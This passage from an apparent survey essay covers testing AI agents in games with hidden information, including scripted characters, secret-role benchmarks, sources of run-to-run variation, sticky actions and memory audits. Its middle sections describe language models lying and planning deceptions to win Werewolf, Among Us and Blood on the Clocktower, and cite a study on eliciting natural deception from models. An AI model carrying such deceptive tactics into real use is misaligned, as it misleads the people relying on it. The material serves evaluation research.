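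Designers can also script a character's attitude to the agent. CrucibleBench's *Old Worlds for New Agents* describes a 12-room text world that tracks how much each character trusts and suspects the agent. In one run, GPT-5.4 needed a recommendation from a captain of the watch. It found a signet ring in the barracks, asked whether it was the captain's, and gave it to him. The game replied that he "softens slightly". On turn 14, the captain's trust reached the required 75 points and he agreed to sponsor the agent.

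These characters respond to the agent, which makes them more realistic than a thief on a fixed route. They are also cheap to run. The first 650 runs, with 13 models, cost $99.59, or about 15 cents each. But the captain's trust depends on rules written in advance, so an agent can succeed by discovering which actions add points, without considering what the captain might be hiding.

### Secret roles played by language models

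In a secret-role game, the other characters can be language models that invent their own lies. Each player gets a role, which works as a type in Harsanyi's sense, and the roles have conflicting goals. Players learn about each other mainly through conversation, so most of the evidence comes from people or models with a reason to shape it. Werewolf is popular enough for this purpose that Google includes it in Game Arena, its platform for comparing how well models play games.

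These games are also useful for studying deception. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Among Us* that it is surprisingly hard to get language models to deceive in a natural way. Many tests use text that the model didn't write, or put it in a situation or persona that forces it to lie. They had models play a text version of the game *Among Us*, in which hidden impostors try to kill the rest of the crew without being caught. An impostor has a reason to deceive but can choose how, and might invent an alibi or accuse somebody else.

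A werewolf has to deceive and a villager has to detect deception, so a single rating can hide differences in how well a model plays each role. Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* therefore rates each model separately in the two roles. In its first tournament, seven models played, with ten matches for each pair, and GPT-5 came out clearly ahead overall.

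In Clocktower Radio, a benchmark based on the game Blood on the Clocktower, two models with nearly the same rating had different win rates on the good and evil sides. Matches are mirrored, so both models play both sides. At one point Kimi K2.6 led with a rating of 1747, followed by MiMo-V2.5-Pro with 1743. Kimi won 76 per cent of its games on the good side and 74 per cent on the evil side, while MiMo won 88 and 58 per cent. MiMo seems to have been better at finding liars than at lying, but Kimi had played only 34 matches and MiMo 26, so some of this difference could be luck.

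Opponents of this kind can anticipate an inference and exploit it, as the thief does in the lamp example. But games against them are hard to repeat. A designer can deal the same roles again, but the players may say different things, and one different accusation on the first day can change the rest of the game. Companies also replace their models, so an opponent may no longer be available a year later.

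### The Blood on the Clocktower benchmark

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, also tested language models on Blood on the Clocktower. The game has a good team and an evil team, and every player has a secret role with a special power. The evil players know who their teammates are, while the good players know only their own roles. One of the evil players is the Demon, who secretly kills someone each night. Each day the players vote on whom to execute, and the good team wins if it executes the Demon before the evil team has killed off the good players.

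Blood on the Clocktower is more complex than Werewolf because every player has a unique role and dead players can keep taking part in the conversation, as Clocktower Radio's *How It Works* explains. The roles' powers give good players clues about each other, but some clues are false, either because an evil player has interfered or because of the game's own rules. A good player therefore has to ask whether other people are lying and whether its own information is correct.

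Patel's ranking rests on 386 games. In each, the good team was all copies of one model and the evil team was all copies of another. Building the benchmark and running the games cost about $20,000 in model usage fees, or roughly $50 per ranked game. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, came first, about 430 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess. Blanco (2026) reports in *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar* that GPT-6 Astra was 580 points ahead of GPT-5.4, released in March.

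An Elo gap of d points corresponds to an expected win rate of

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

This gives GPT-6 Astra a win rate of 92 per cent against Claude Opus 4.6 and 97 per cent against GPT-5.4, the same figures Patel and Blanco give. The gaps also imply that GPT-5.4 is 150 points behind Claude Opus 4.6, so it would win about 30 per cent of games between the two. Patel concludes that within a few months models have become much better at staying coherent over a long game, coordinating with each other and reasoning strategically, but he still sees limits in their long-term strategy.

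One game shows what the better models can do. GPT-6 Astra played the evil team against Claude Opus 5.5. The Demon pretended to be the Investigator, a good role that learns who the evil players might be. An evil teammate, whose power worked even after death, privately suggested that the Demon accuse it. The Demon did so, and the good players executed the teammate. The Undertaker, a good player, then used its power to learn the dead player's role and truthfully announced that the player had been evil. The good team now trusted the Demon more than any other player, and the evil team won.

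The good players' inference was reasonable, because a real Investigator would often accuse evil players, and evil players rarely give up one of their own. The evil team expected this reasoning and sacrificed a player to exploit it, just as the thief gives up the lamp to get the key. The Undertaker's evidence was true but still led the good team to the wrong conclusion. The private message proposed the sacrifice in advance, so we know the evil team planned the trick.

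In another game, Claude Opus 5.5 played the evil team against Claude Opus 4.6. One good player was the Saint, whose execution makes evil win immediately. The good players had identified the Demon and were about to execute him. They didn't know that one of his teammates would become the new Demon if he died. She joined the accusers and proposed that if the game continued after the execution, the Saint must have been lying about his role and should be executed next. The Saint agreed, expecting the game to end. Before he died, the Demon urged the others to hold the Saint to the agreement.

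The proposed test sounds logical because executing the only Demon would end the game. It fails if the Demon has a successor, and only the evil team knew that this Demon had one. To propose the test, the agent had to work out what the good players would conclude from an event that hadn't happened yet. In interactive POMDP terms, it predicted how their beliefs would change and chose its words accordingly.

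Judging by the ratings, the models' bluffing and deduction seem to have developed unequally. According to Blanco, OpenAI's lead comes from playing the good side, where its models are more sceptical of isolated pieces of evidence. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are almost equally good at lying. If Blanco is right, GPT-6 Astra's high rating is due in good part to its resistance to tricks like the false Investigator, and the ranking isn't simply a list of the best liars. Researchers can examine this further using the 538 games published on the project's website, which include the full reasoning of every player.

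The design may make coordination easier than it would be in a team of different models. Costarelli, Allen and colleagues (2024) describe a possible example in *GAMEBENCH*, involving Codenames, a word game in which one player gives clues to a teammate. Their human player, paired with a friend, failed to win two of three matches against AI teams. They suggest that copies of the same model can predict each other's thinking better than two people can. Patel's evil teams may have the same advantage. A test with different models on the same team would show whether they coordinate as well as copies of one model do.

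### Human players

People are the hardest opponents to predict. They may play badly because they are bored, take revenge on somebody who betrayed them, or form an alliance with a friend, and no list of opponent types covers all these behaviors. They also learn from one game to the next, so if an agent repeats a successful bluff, it may soon stop working.

Cicero, an AI system that Meta built to play Diplomacy, faced opponents with hidden goals. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin and colleagues (2022) entered it anonymously in 40 games of an online league, against 82 people. Its average score was more than double that of the human players, and it ranked in the top 10 per cent of those who had played more than one game. Anonymity mattered because players who knew they were negotiating with a machine might have trusted it less or tried to exploit it.

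The 40 games took about two months, and nobody could repeat them with the same opponents in the same state of mind. Many studies therefore use very few human games. GAMEBENCH includes two secret-role games, *Are You the Traitor?* and *Two Rooms and a Boom*, but Costarelli and colleagues list no average human score for either, and they warn against reading much into their human results because they had few matches. Games against humans are the most realistic test of whether an agent can infer people's goals, but they are the hardest to run in the numbers needed for a precise score.

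## Why the same agent gets different results in the same game

Human opponents make a game hard to repeat, but an agent can also win once and lose the next time against the same scripted characters. This is an example of *non-determinism*, which means that the same agent can get different results from the same starting position. The differences have five sources, some in the game and others in the agent or the software that runs the test, so an evaluator who sees a score change needs to know where the change came from.

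### Five sources of variation

The game engine may use random numbers. Côté and colleagues note that in some text adventures the command "go up" works 75 per cent of the time and otherwise the player falls back to an earlier room. Other games randomize the layout of a maze, the outcome of a fight or a code word. The games that TextWorld generated in 2018 had no such randomness, so the same commands always led to the same state.

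The language model adds randomness of its own. It computes a probability for each possible next token and usually draws one at random. A setting called *temperature* controls how often it picks less likely tokens. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) explains that the output still varies even at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token. Computers round their calculations, and the rounding can depend on the hardware and on how many requests the server processes together. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a small rounding difference can change which one the model picks. Some providers accept a seed for the random draws, but *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) reports that one provider's output varied even with the seed fixed.

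Other players' choices also change from run to run. Chess has no dice, so all the variation between two games comes from the players. *Seeding for Success* (Goodman, Perez-Liebana and Lucas, 2025) gives the example of a player who happens to choose an opening that his stronger opponent knows very well. On another day he might choose a different opening and do better.

Small early differences between runs can grow. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs of the same coding agent, at temperature 0, on the same software problem. The model's reasoning was identical for the first 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, the agent then searched a single file and put its correction in the wrong place. In the second, it searched a whole directory and solved the problem. The initial difference has to come from one of the other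 sources, but how much it grows affects how much it matters.

Finally, the testing software can fail. *Same Agent, Different Score*, a blog post about small language models playing *Zork*, describes a harness that sent the game a made-up command whenever a call to the model timed out. In one run, these commands did so much damage that the game ended with a score of −10.

### A thief with a timetable

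A deterministic game can look random to the agent. Suppose an invisible thief walks around the four-room ring in one direction, entering a new room every turn and taking whatever is on the floor. The agent leaves a lamp in B and comes back two turns later. The thief enters B every fourth turn, so if the agent tries this at many different times, the lamp disappears half the time, seemingly at random.

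In the POMDP for this game, every transition has probability 0 or 1. The ½ appears only in the agent's belief, and it is correct for an agent that doesn't know where the thief is on its round. But an agent that records when things disappear can work out the timetable and then predict every theft. If the thief instead tossed a coin at each visit, the agent could not do this, however long it watched.

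The example also shows that "the same starting position" has to mean the same state. Two episodes can open with the same view of an empty room A while the thief is at different points on its round. If the agent wins one and loses the other, it has not had different results from the same position, because the episodes started in different states that the agent couldn't tell apart.

An evaluator can replay a fixed list of commands to find out whether a game's thief follows a timetable or steals at random. With the same seed, the lamp should disappear on the same turn every time, even if the thief steals at random, because the seed also fixes his random choices. If the result varies, something outside the seeded engine is changing. The evaluator then replays the same commands with other seeds. A thief on a timetable still takes the lamp on the same turn, but a random thief sometimes leaves it.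 *Interactive Fiction Games* (2019) uses a similar test on the games in Jericho and labels a game "stochastic" if its solution changes with the seed. The thief in *Zork* follows a fixed route but steals at random.

The difference also matters during play. Côté and colleagues note that people often save a text adventure before a risky command so that they can try again. Retrying may work if the command failed by chance. If it failed because game events follow a fixed timetable, the same command at the same moment will always fail, and the player has to change the plan.

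### Holding the other sources fixed

To measure one source of variation, an evaluator holds the others fixed and repeats the game:

| To measure the effect of | Hold fixed | Vary |
|---|---|---|
| The engine's draws | A scripted agent and scripted rivals | The game's seed |
| The model's own sampling | The game's seed and scripted rivals | Repeated runs with the same model |
| The rivals' choices | The game's seed and a scripted agent | The rivals' seeds, or repeated calls to rival models |

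Suppose the agent in the four-room illustration follows the best policy but chooses at random whether to try B or D first. Both orders win 81 per cent of games on average. The agent plays each seed many times, and the seed also fixes whether the second character would take the key on each turn. The agent wins every time on 70 per cent of seeds and loses every time on 8 per cent, while on the other 22 per cent the result depends on which room it tries first.

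The variance of a single result is 0.806 × 0.194 = 0.156. With the seed fixed, results vary only on those 22 per cent of seeds, where the agent wins half the time and the variance is ¼. The average remaining variance is therefore 0.222 × ¼ = 0.055, or 35 per cent of the total. The agent's choice causes about a third of the variation and the engine's draws cause the rest. If the agent always tried B first, the engine would cause all of it.

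This calculation assumes that a different move by the agent doesn't change the second character's luck. Many engines take random numbers from a single list as they need them, so one extra draw early in the game shifts all the later ones. Two runs with the same seed may then share very little after the agent's first different move. Goodman and colleagues avoid this by using separate seeds for game events, for the shuffling that hides information from the players' programs, and for each player. When they fixed all the seeds, several test games replayed identically. They warn that replays could still differ if computing time is limited, because a program may complete more or less computation in the same 50 milliseconds.

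They then measured how much the engine's random draws affect the result in 15 board and card games. The players were programs that plan by trying out many partly random continuations. For each of 200 game seeds, two or three copies of the same program played 1,000 games, with the game seed fixed and the players' own seeds varied. In Connect 4, which has no random draws, the first player's win rate varied by only 8 percentage points across the 200 sets of games, about as much as chance would produce. It varied by 32 points in the card game Dominion and by 100 points in a short form of poker, where the first player always won with some shuffles and always lost with others.

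Goodman and colleagues also measured the effects of different sources of randomness within a game. In Catan, a random map determines where each resource is available, and dice rolls determine when players receive it. The middle 95 per cent of win rates spanned 31 percentage points across different maps, compared with 11 across different sequences of dice rolls. In most games, the random seed mattered more as the players improved, because strong players make better use of a lucky start. Better agents therefore won't necessarily produce more consistent results.

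Older games may have no seed setting, but a researcher can add one. *Solving Interactive Fiction Games via Partial Evaluation and Bounded Model Checking* (2020) describes replacing the random-number function in a text-adventure engine with a simple generator that always starts from the same seed. A solution found by a computer search could then be checked in the real game.

Rivals are harder to hold fixed unless they follow a script. A recorded rival, which repeats its moves from an earlier game, works only as long as the agent also repeats its own. If the agent changes its move in chess, the recorded reply might not even be legal. In Werewolf, suppose the agent accused Anna in the recorded game and Ben defended her. If the agent accuses Ben in the next run, the recorded Ben still defends Anna, though nobody has accused her, and the other players vote as they did after the earlier debate.

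The recording fails because it is an open-loop policy, which repeats the same actions whatever happens, while the original player chose its actions in response to what it saw. A single game doesn't show what that player would have done in other situations. An evaluator can still replay the recording up to a chosen turn and let live players continue from there. Cui and colleagues provide software that does this for text adventures, returning control to the model after the replay. In a game with several language models, each would also need its own record of the earlier turns.

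### Repeated runs in coding tests

Some of the most detailed evidence on repeated runs comes from coding tests, where the agent works alone. Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models in two harnesses and at two temperature settings. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on the same 500 software problems, for 60,000 attempts in total. A combination's highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Researchers often report the score from a single pass through the problems, so an apparent improvement of two or three points may be luck.

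Runs still varied at temperature 0, where one agent's scores ranged from 19.8 to 25.2 per cent. For another model, DeepSWE-preview, the median position of the first difference between two runs moved from the 5th token to the 56th, but the runs still diverged. This model also performed worse at temperature 0, solving 20.4 per cent of the problems, compared with 31.4 per cent in the same harness at its recommended temperature. An evaluator who lowers the temperature to get steadier scores may therefore be testing a weaker agent.

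The average over 500 problems also hides much larger variation between attempts at the same problem. In the other harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4 per cent of problems on an average attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9 per cent at least once but only 15.5 per cent every time. A single game is more like one of these problems than the whole benchmark.

*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) studied one task in more depth. The agent had to improve a program that predicts which flights will leave late. The score was the probability that the program would rank a randomly chosen late flight above a punctual one. Three harnesses were each paired with two models, and each of the six pairings was run 52 times. After runs that broke the rules were excluded, the six average scores lay within 0.0095 of each other, but the scores of a typical pairing had a standard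 deviation of 0.0107. When two harnesses were compared on the same model using three runs of each, the one with the lower overall average scored higher 28 to 44 per cent of the time.

In the cases that Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka checked, retraining a finished program from scratch changed its score by only about 0.0002, so nearly all of this variation arose while the agent was working. Some of it may come from changes that the companies hosting the models made during the study. *The Price of an Explanation* (2026) describes a more controlled comparison. Eight runs of a search guided by a language model, all with the same search seed and starting samples, still produced different scores on 23 of 120 tasks.

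The coding tests have no rivals and no thief who moves things while the agent is elsewhere. These add further variation to a game, so the variation in the coding results is a reasonable rough minimum for games of similar difficulty. Very easy games can produce no variation at all. In Cui and colleagues' tests, several models got full marks on the TextWorld games in all five runs.

### Repeated runs in games

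The evidence from games is more limited, but the differences can be very large. In *Same Agent, Different Score*, the model Gemma 4 26B played *Zork* five times, with at most 100 turns per game, and scored 25, 25, 0, 40 and 5, so the average of 19 represents none of the games well. It usually took risks early and died in four of the five games. The post attributes the spread to small random choices by the model adding up over many moves. But *Zork* itself also has random events, and separating the two effects would require repeated games from a fixed seed.

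*RevengeBench* (2026) comes closer to isolating one source of this variation. It tests how well a model can reconstruct a game-playing bot's program by observing its behavior. In three of the games, results with the same bot and opponents varied from run to run about as much as they did between different bots, or more.

The clearest example with several language models comes from *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026). In its four-company supply chain, a retailer orders from a distributor, the distributor from a factory, and the factory from a supplier. A separate agent runs each company for 12 rounds and can see that company's situation and a public message board, but not the other companies' stock or cash. Amar divides the variance of each company's orders by the variance of customer demand, so a ratio above 1 means that the company's orders vary more than demand does.

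GPT-6 Luna ran all four companies in a version where a fire stops the supplier's production for three rounds. Amar played it twice with the same three seeds for customer demand:

| Demand seed | Retailer, run 1 | Retailer, run 2 | Supplier, run 1 | Supplier, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0 | 13.6 | 8.0 | 134.2 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 8.5 | 6.6 | 94.2 |
| 3 | 14.2 | 14.3 | 94.2 | 28.0 |

The retailer's ratios were fairly similar in the two runs, but the supplier's ratio, at the other end of the chain, rose seventeenfold with one seed and fell by 70 per cent with another. Each company responds to orders from the one below, so a small change in the retailer's orders can become a large change in the supplier's.

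Amar attributes the differences to the model's sampling. She also raised the limit on the model's output between the two runs, but no call failed in either, so this probably had little effect. The results can't separate an agent's own sampling from its rivals' choices, because the same model made every decision. Replacing three of the companies with scripted ones would isolate the remaining agent's sampling.

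Failed calls to models distorted some of Amar's other games because the game recorded each one as an order of zero. In the first round of tests, this happened in 22 of 288 decisions by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, mostly because its output was cut off, and in 8 of 288 by GPT-6 Luna, which had exceeded a limit on requests per minute. The errors were easy to miss because the models often chose to order nothing. Amar now records failed calls separately from the agents' decisions.

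The rerun also changed the fire's apparent effect. In the first round, the factory's average ratio was 63.6 without a fire and 59.5 with one, although some of the games without a fire included failed calls. In the second round, it was 17.1 without a fire and 99.4 with one. In both rounds, however, the two models that Amar reran made orders more variable at every company than did a script that passes each order on unchanged.

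## When hidden information makes no difference to the score

Random events make scores less steady, but a test of hidden information needs some. If a game runs the same way every time, an agent can win without looking at anything, and hiding rooms from that agent doesn't lower its score.

### The fixed-sequence argument

The argument assumes that the game always starts in the same state and that the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state. The other characters must therefore also start in the same places with the same goals and respond to the same events in the same way.

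A list of actions then determines everything that happens in an episode, including the score. A game with a turn limit has a finite number of such lists, so at least one of them gets the highest possible score. The four-room illustration, with four actions and five turns, has 4⁵ = 1,024 lists, which a computer could try in a moment.

In a game without randomness, an agent that reacts to what it sees can't beat the best list, because its reactions also produce one of the 1,024 lists. If it chooses partly at random, its expected score is an average over several lists, which can't be higher than the best list's score. Ellis and colleagues show that for teams, some optimal joint policy likewise uses only the time step and each agent's identity.

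An agent that plays a fixed list of moves ignores its observations, so its score would stay the same even if a designer blacked out every room. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) shows, in a proof about an agent that moves mostly at random, that the observation function drops out of the probabilities when a policy ignores observations.

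The premise of a fixed start can fail if a second character's goal changes between episodes. In a variant of the illustration, the key always starts in B and the second character always starts in C. The character moves one room after each of the agent's turns, going to B, back to C and then to D. If it is a wanderer, it touches nothing, and the agent wins with "move to B, take, move to C". If it is a collector, it picks up the key in B and puts it down in D, and the agent wins by waiting for two turns, moving to D, taking the key and moving to C. The agent needs no observations as long as the character is of the same kind in every episode.

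If the engine instead chooses the character's kind by coin toss at the start of each episode, no fixed list wins more than half the games, because five turns are too few to try both rooms. But an agent can win every game by walking to B and checking whether the key is still there after the character's visit. If it is, the agent takes it, and otherwise the agent goes to D. Blacking out room B would now reduce the best possible score from 100 to 50 per cent.

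In the original illustration, the key's location and the second character's steps are random too. The table shows the best win rates for a series of agents, each able to use more information than the one before. The last column is for a version in which the agent needs the key to enter C.

| What the agent can use | Original illustration | Exit locked without the key |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed list of actions | 46% | 46% |
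| The latest observation only | 81% | 63% |
| All its observations so far | 81% | 81% |
| The full state on every turn | 92% | 92% |

In the original game, observations raise the score by 35 percentage points, and hiding the other rooms lowers it by 11. Memory adds nothing, because the agent can walk around the ring from A through B and C to D, choosing each step from its view of the current room. When the exit is locked, the agent has to go back through A, where without memory it can do little better than choose at random. A game can therefore reward observation without rewarding memory, so a designer who wants to test memory has to check for it separately.

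A longer turn limit can undo much of the effect of the random start. With a sixth turn, a fixed list can visit both rooms: move to B, take, move to C, move to D, take, move to C. This list wins 75 per cent of games in the original illustration, against 81 per cent for the best closed-loop policy.

### Knowing the sequence

The main objection is that the argument proves only that a winning list of moves exists, and a newcomer doesn't know that list. A language model playing a deterministic dungeon for the first time still has to find the keys, and the hidden rooms make that harder. Claude Opus 5 took 28 turns more than the minimum even in its successful run through James's dungeon.

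The puzzle games in ARC-AGI-3 show how large the difference can be. ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a program that scores 100 per cent on all the public games by replaying the moves of human players. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports that in July GPT-5.6-sol averaged 13.3 per cent on the same 25 games without a special harness. With a harness that, like Schema, let it model each game in code, it scored 85.1 per cent, still below the replay program. Both faced the same hidden rules, but only the model had to work them out.

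The objection is therefore correct for an agent's first encounter with a game, but many tests can't guarantee a first encounter. Published walkthroughs contain winning lists for the classic text adventures, and GPT-6 Astra recalled the one for *Zork I* on its first step. Repeated attempts can also supply the list. In *EvoTest* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025), agents played the same text adventure several times, always from an identical start. After each episode, a second model rewrote the agent's instructions and stored the actions that had raised the score. If the agent reached the same situation again, the harness could give it the command that had worked there. This was the only method tested that won any games, and it won two, *Detective* and *Library*.

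Lou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-TTL*, went further and optimised the instructions for the model that rewrites the playing model's instructions. The playing model, Gemini 3 Flash, stayed the same throughout. In the game *Balances*, its instructions came to include a numbered list of commands to type from the start, and its score rose from 10 to 25 over six episodes. In *Detective*, its average score over six episodes was 253, compared with 122 without learning. These are real improvements, and the researchers set out to measure learning from earlier attempts. But a high score in the sixth episode is much weaker evidence of how the agent handles hidden information than a high score in the first.

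Following a known list also takes some skill. Cui and colleagues include a game, Simon Says, in which the model only has to repeat the actions it is given. In one version, the model sees the whole list at the start and has to keep its place. Scores on these games correlated at 0.79 with scores on the full set of text adventures. Models may therefore differ on such tests partly because some are better at following a sequence, although stronger models are probably better at most things.

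The ARC Prize Foundation deals with the problem by keeping 110 games private and leaving scores on the public games off its official leaderboard. At the launch in March 2026, the best score on the private games that it uses to test commercial models was 0.5 per cent. Scores have risen greatly since then, but the design still makes it difficult for a model to know the solution in advance.

### Atari games and sticky actions

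Researchers met this problem long before they tested language models on games. The Arcade Learning Environment lets programs play old Atari games through an emulator. Each game starts in the same state, and in almost all of them the same joystick movements always have the same result. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado and colleagues, 2018) describes an algorithm called the Brute that exploits this predictability.

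The Brute keeps a tree of every sequence of actions it has tried and the points each one earned. Because nothing varies, it needs to try each action only once to know the result. It replays the best sequence found so far and occasionally makes a random move to look for a better one. In an earlier comparison, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

To separate memorised sequences from responsive play, Machado and colleagues introduced *sticky actions*. At each step, with probability ς, the emulator repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. They set ς to 0.25 and compared the Brute with DQN, a neural network that learns to choose actions from the screen:

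| Game | Brute, no sticky actions | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no sticky actions | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute lost more than half its score in every game, while DQN's scores hardly changed. Judged only on Asterix and Space Invaders without sticky actions, the Brute would have ranked well above DQN. The software package *Dopamine* (2018) later turned sticky actions on by default. Scores with Dopamine were usually lower when sticky actions were on, but the learning method Rainbow stayed ahead of DQN.

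Varying only the start worked less well. Some researchers had begun each episode with a random number of idle steps, or from a position taken from a person's game. Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still do well in these tests, because everything after the start remains deterministic. An agent that can tell which start it has been given needs only one memorized list of actions for each. Similarly, if a rival has two possible goals, the agent can go back to playing from memory once it has identified the goal.

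Sticky actions make an agent watch the screen, but they don't make hidden information important. Most of what matters in these Atari games is visible, so an agent that watches can do well without inferring much. Randomness is necessary but not sufficient for hidden information to affect the best possible score.

### StarCraft units with only a clock

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, or SMAC, was meant as a direct test of how agents handle hidden information. In each of its 14 battles, a team of learning agents fights an army controlled by the game. Each agent commands one unit and sees only the area around it. By 2022, the best methods won nearly every battle on most maps.

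To test how much these agents relied on what they saw, Ellis and colleagues trained a second set that received only the time step and their own identity. The learning algorithm could still use the full state during training, as is usual in this kind of test. On several maps, including 2s3z, these blind agents did as well as the originals. On others, such as 27m_vs_30m, they did clearly worse but still won many battles. They failed to learn a good policy on only four maps.

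A second experiment supported this result. One of the training methods, QMIX, learns to estimate how much reward the team will collect from each point in the battle onward. Ellis and colleagues hid everything about the battle except the time step and tried to reconstruct these estimates. On all but one of the maps they tested, the average error was less than 12 per cent of the average estimate. The battles were so similar from one episode to the next that the time step was almost enough to estimate the team's future reward.

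SMACv2, a redesign of SMAC, draws new teams and starting positions for every episode. In some battles, the two sides start in mirrored positions, and in others, the enemies surround the agents' team. Sight and attack ranges now also depend on the type of unit. With these changes, the blind agents failed to learn a good policy on any map. Random starts probably worked better here than in Atari because SMACv2 generates too many for an agent to store a list of actions for each.

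*Attention-Based Recurrence for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Stochastic Partial Observability* (Phan, Ritz and colleagues, 2023) proposed another version, MessySMAC, with more varied starts and random errors in what the units see. The varied starts are essential. If the errors were the only random element, the fixed-sequence argument would still apply, because an agent that ignores its observations is unaffected by errors in them.

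Even in a random game, hidden information may not matter much. Ellis and colleagues therefore define *meaningful partial observability* for teams, which requires that one agent observe something relevant to a teammate's present or future actions that the teammate neither knows nor can infer from its own observations. The original SMAC rarely met this condition. Units could see further than they could shoot, and enemies started nearby, so each unit could usually see what it needed.

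Ellis and colleagues added a rule to SMACv2 to create a test that does meet the condition. The first agent to spot an enemy can see it normally, but each teammate can see that enemy only with probability p. They recommend setting p to 0, so that its teammates have to infer the enemy's presence from what the first agent does. Teams came close to solving several battles with p = 1, but they struggled with p = 0 and did almost as badly with p = 0.5.

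The experiment also showed that SMAC's list of available actions leaks hidden information, as lists of valid commands do in text adventures. SMAC normally gives agents this list, and an attack appears on it only when the enemy is in range. Hiding enemies made little difference when agents had the list, so Ellis and colleagues removed it.

For a single agent among characters with hidden goals, a similar definition would require that a hidden fact affect which action is best, that the agent be unable to read it from the current view, and that the agent be able to learn about it in time to act. The second character's kind meets all three requirements in the version with the collector. In the original illustration, it doesn't affect which action is best, because the agent should go to B and then D whether the character is a thief or a wanderer. The character's kind still changes the chance of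 winning, but knowing it wouldn't help the agent.

### Partners who learn the same routine

Agents that train together can make a game predictable even when its rules do not. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which four agents each choose an action and try to predict what the others will choose. Agents with memory and a view of their neighbours' last actions scored 9.97. Agents with neither still scored 9.23, because all four had settled into a routine that required no information.

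When the researchers replaced two of the four with partners that followed fixed cycles, scores for every type of agent dropped to between 4 and 5 points. The researchers then trained new agents alongside these partners, which started each episode at a random point in their cycles. Agents with memory learned to recognise where their partners were in the cycle and predict what came next. Agents without memory did worse, and blind agents failed. The partners' rules were deterministic, so the random starting point alone made observation and memory necessary.

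This suggests a simple way to improve a game with scripted characters. A thief on a timetable could begin each episode at a different point on its round, and a guard could have a different target each time. Memory helps most when the hidden facts vary between episodes but persist within them. The designer doesn't need to make every step random, and too much randomness can make memory useless again. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that past observations may reveal little about the present state of a highly random world. If the thief moved every object to a random room on every turn, remembering where the lamp had been would be pointless.

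### How often memory helps

The same researchers later checked how often popular tests reward memory. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026) covers 37 scenarios, including StarCraft-style battles, the cooking game Overcooked, the card game Hanabi and robots whose limbs are controlled by different agents. The researchers trained agents with memory and agents that saw only the latest observation, using ten seeds for each.

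For each of the ten seeds, the researchers subtract the score of the agent without memory from the score of the agent with memory. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test then ranks the differences by size and checks whether the positive ones outweigh the negative ones by more than chance would explain. If memory made no difference, the agent with memory would score higher on all ten seeds with probability 1/2¹⁰, or about 0.001. The significance threshold is 0.05.

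They also required evidence that the agents with memory were using it. Their measure, *history–action relevance*, is the amount that an agent's history tells us about its next action beyond what the current observation already tells us:

relevance = uncertainty about the action given the observation − uncertainty given the observation and the history

Suppose that in the four-room illustration with the locked exit, an agent that sees an empty A goes to B two times out of three and to D the rest of the time. Given only this view, the uncertainty about its next move is 0.92 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Knowing whether the agent had already visited B would remove all of that uncertainty, so the history adds 0.92 bits of information. In the original game, where the agent can walk around the ring, the view alone determines the move and the history adds nothing. Because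 estimates from limited data are rarely exactly zero, the researchers compared each result with the value they got after shuffling the agents' actions.

Memory reliably improved scores in 16 of the 37 scenarios, including all 12 StarCraft-style maps but none of the 16 Overcooked layouts. Five of the Overcooked layouts hide no information, so memory helped in half of the 32 scenarios where it might have. Yet agents' actions depended on their history in all 37. An agent may use its history without scoring higher, so a test doesn't necessarily require memory just because agents use it.

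The StarCraft result looks odd beside the success of the blind agents in SMAC. One possible explanation is that an agent with memory can count turns, and so can follow a memorised list of actions turn by turn. An agent that sees only the present can't do this unless it is given the time step. Some of the benefit of memory could therefore come from timing rather than from keeping track of hidden enemies. The audit also found that one agent's private information helped to predict a teammate's actions on 67 per cent of the maps in both the old and the new style, so the redesign may have changed less in this respect than its designers hoped.

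It is also hard to interpret a result in which memory doesn't help. Hanabi players see everyone's cards except their own, and the game is a standard test of reasoning about hidden information. The audit found no reliable benefit from memory in Hanabi, but Tessera and colleagues attribute this to the training methods, which failed to use memory well. Their 43 per cent figure reflects what two widely used methods learned, and better agents might benefit from memory in more of the scenarios.

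Control theory gives a precise example of how an agent can miss the value of information. In *Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations*, Maynard-Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2026) study a system in which larger actions produce clearer observations. They compare a fixed list of actions with two controllers that use feedback, one that treats its best estimate of the state as correct and one that sometimes acts only to get a clearer observation.

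When observations carry little information, no controller can beat the fixed list by more than a constant amount, however long the task lasts. When they carry a lot, both feedback controllers have an advantage over it that grows with the length of the task. At intermediate levels, only the controller that probes has a growing advantage. The controller that doesn't probe makes small moves when its estimate is small, so it learns little and keeps making them. An evaluator who tested only that controller would wrongly conclude that feedback hardly matters. Testing only an agent that never goes back to check a room in a text adventure could lead to the same mistake.

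### Memory improvability

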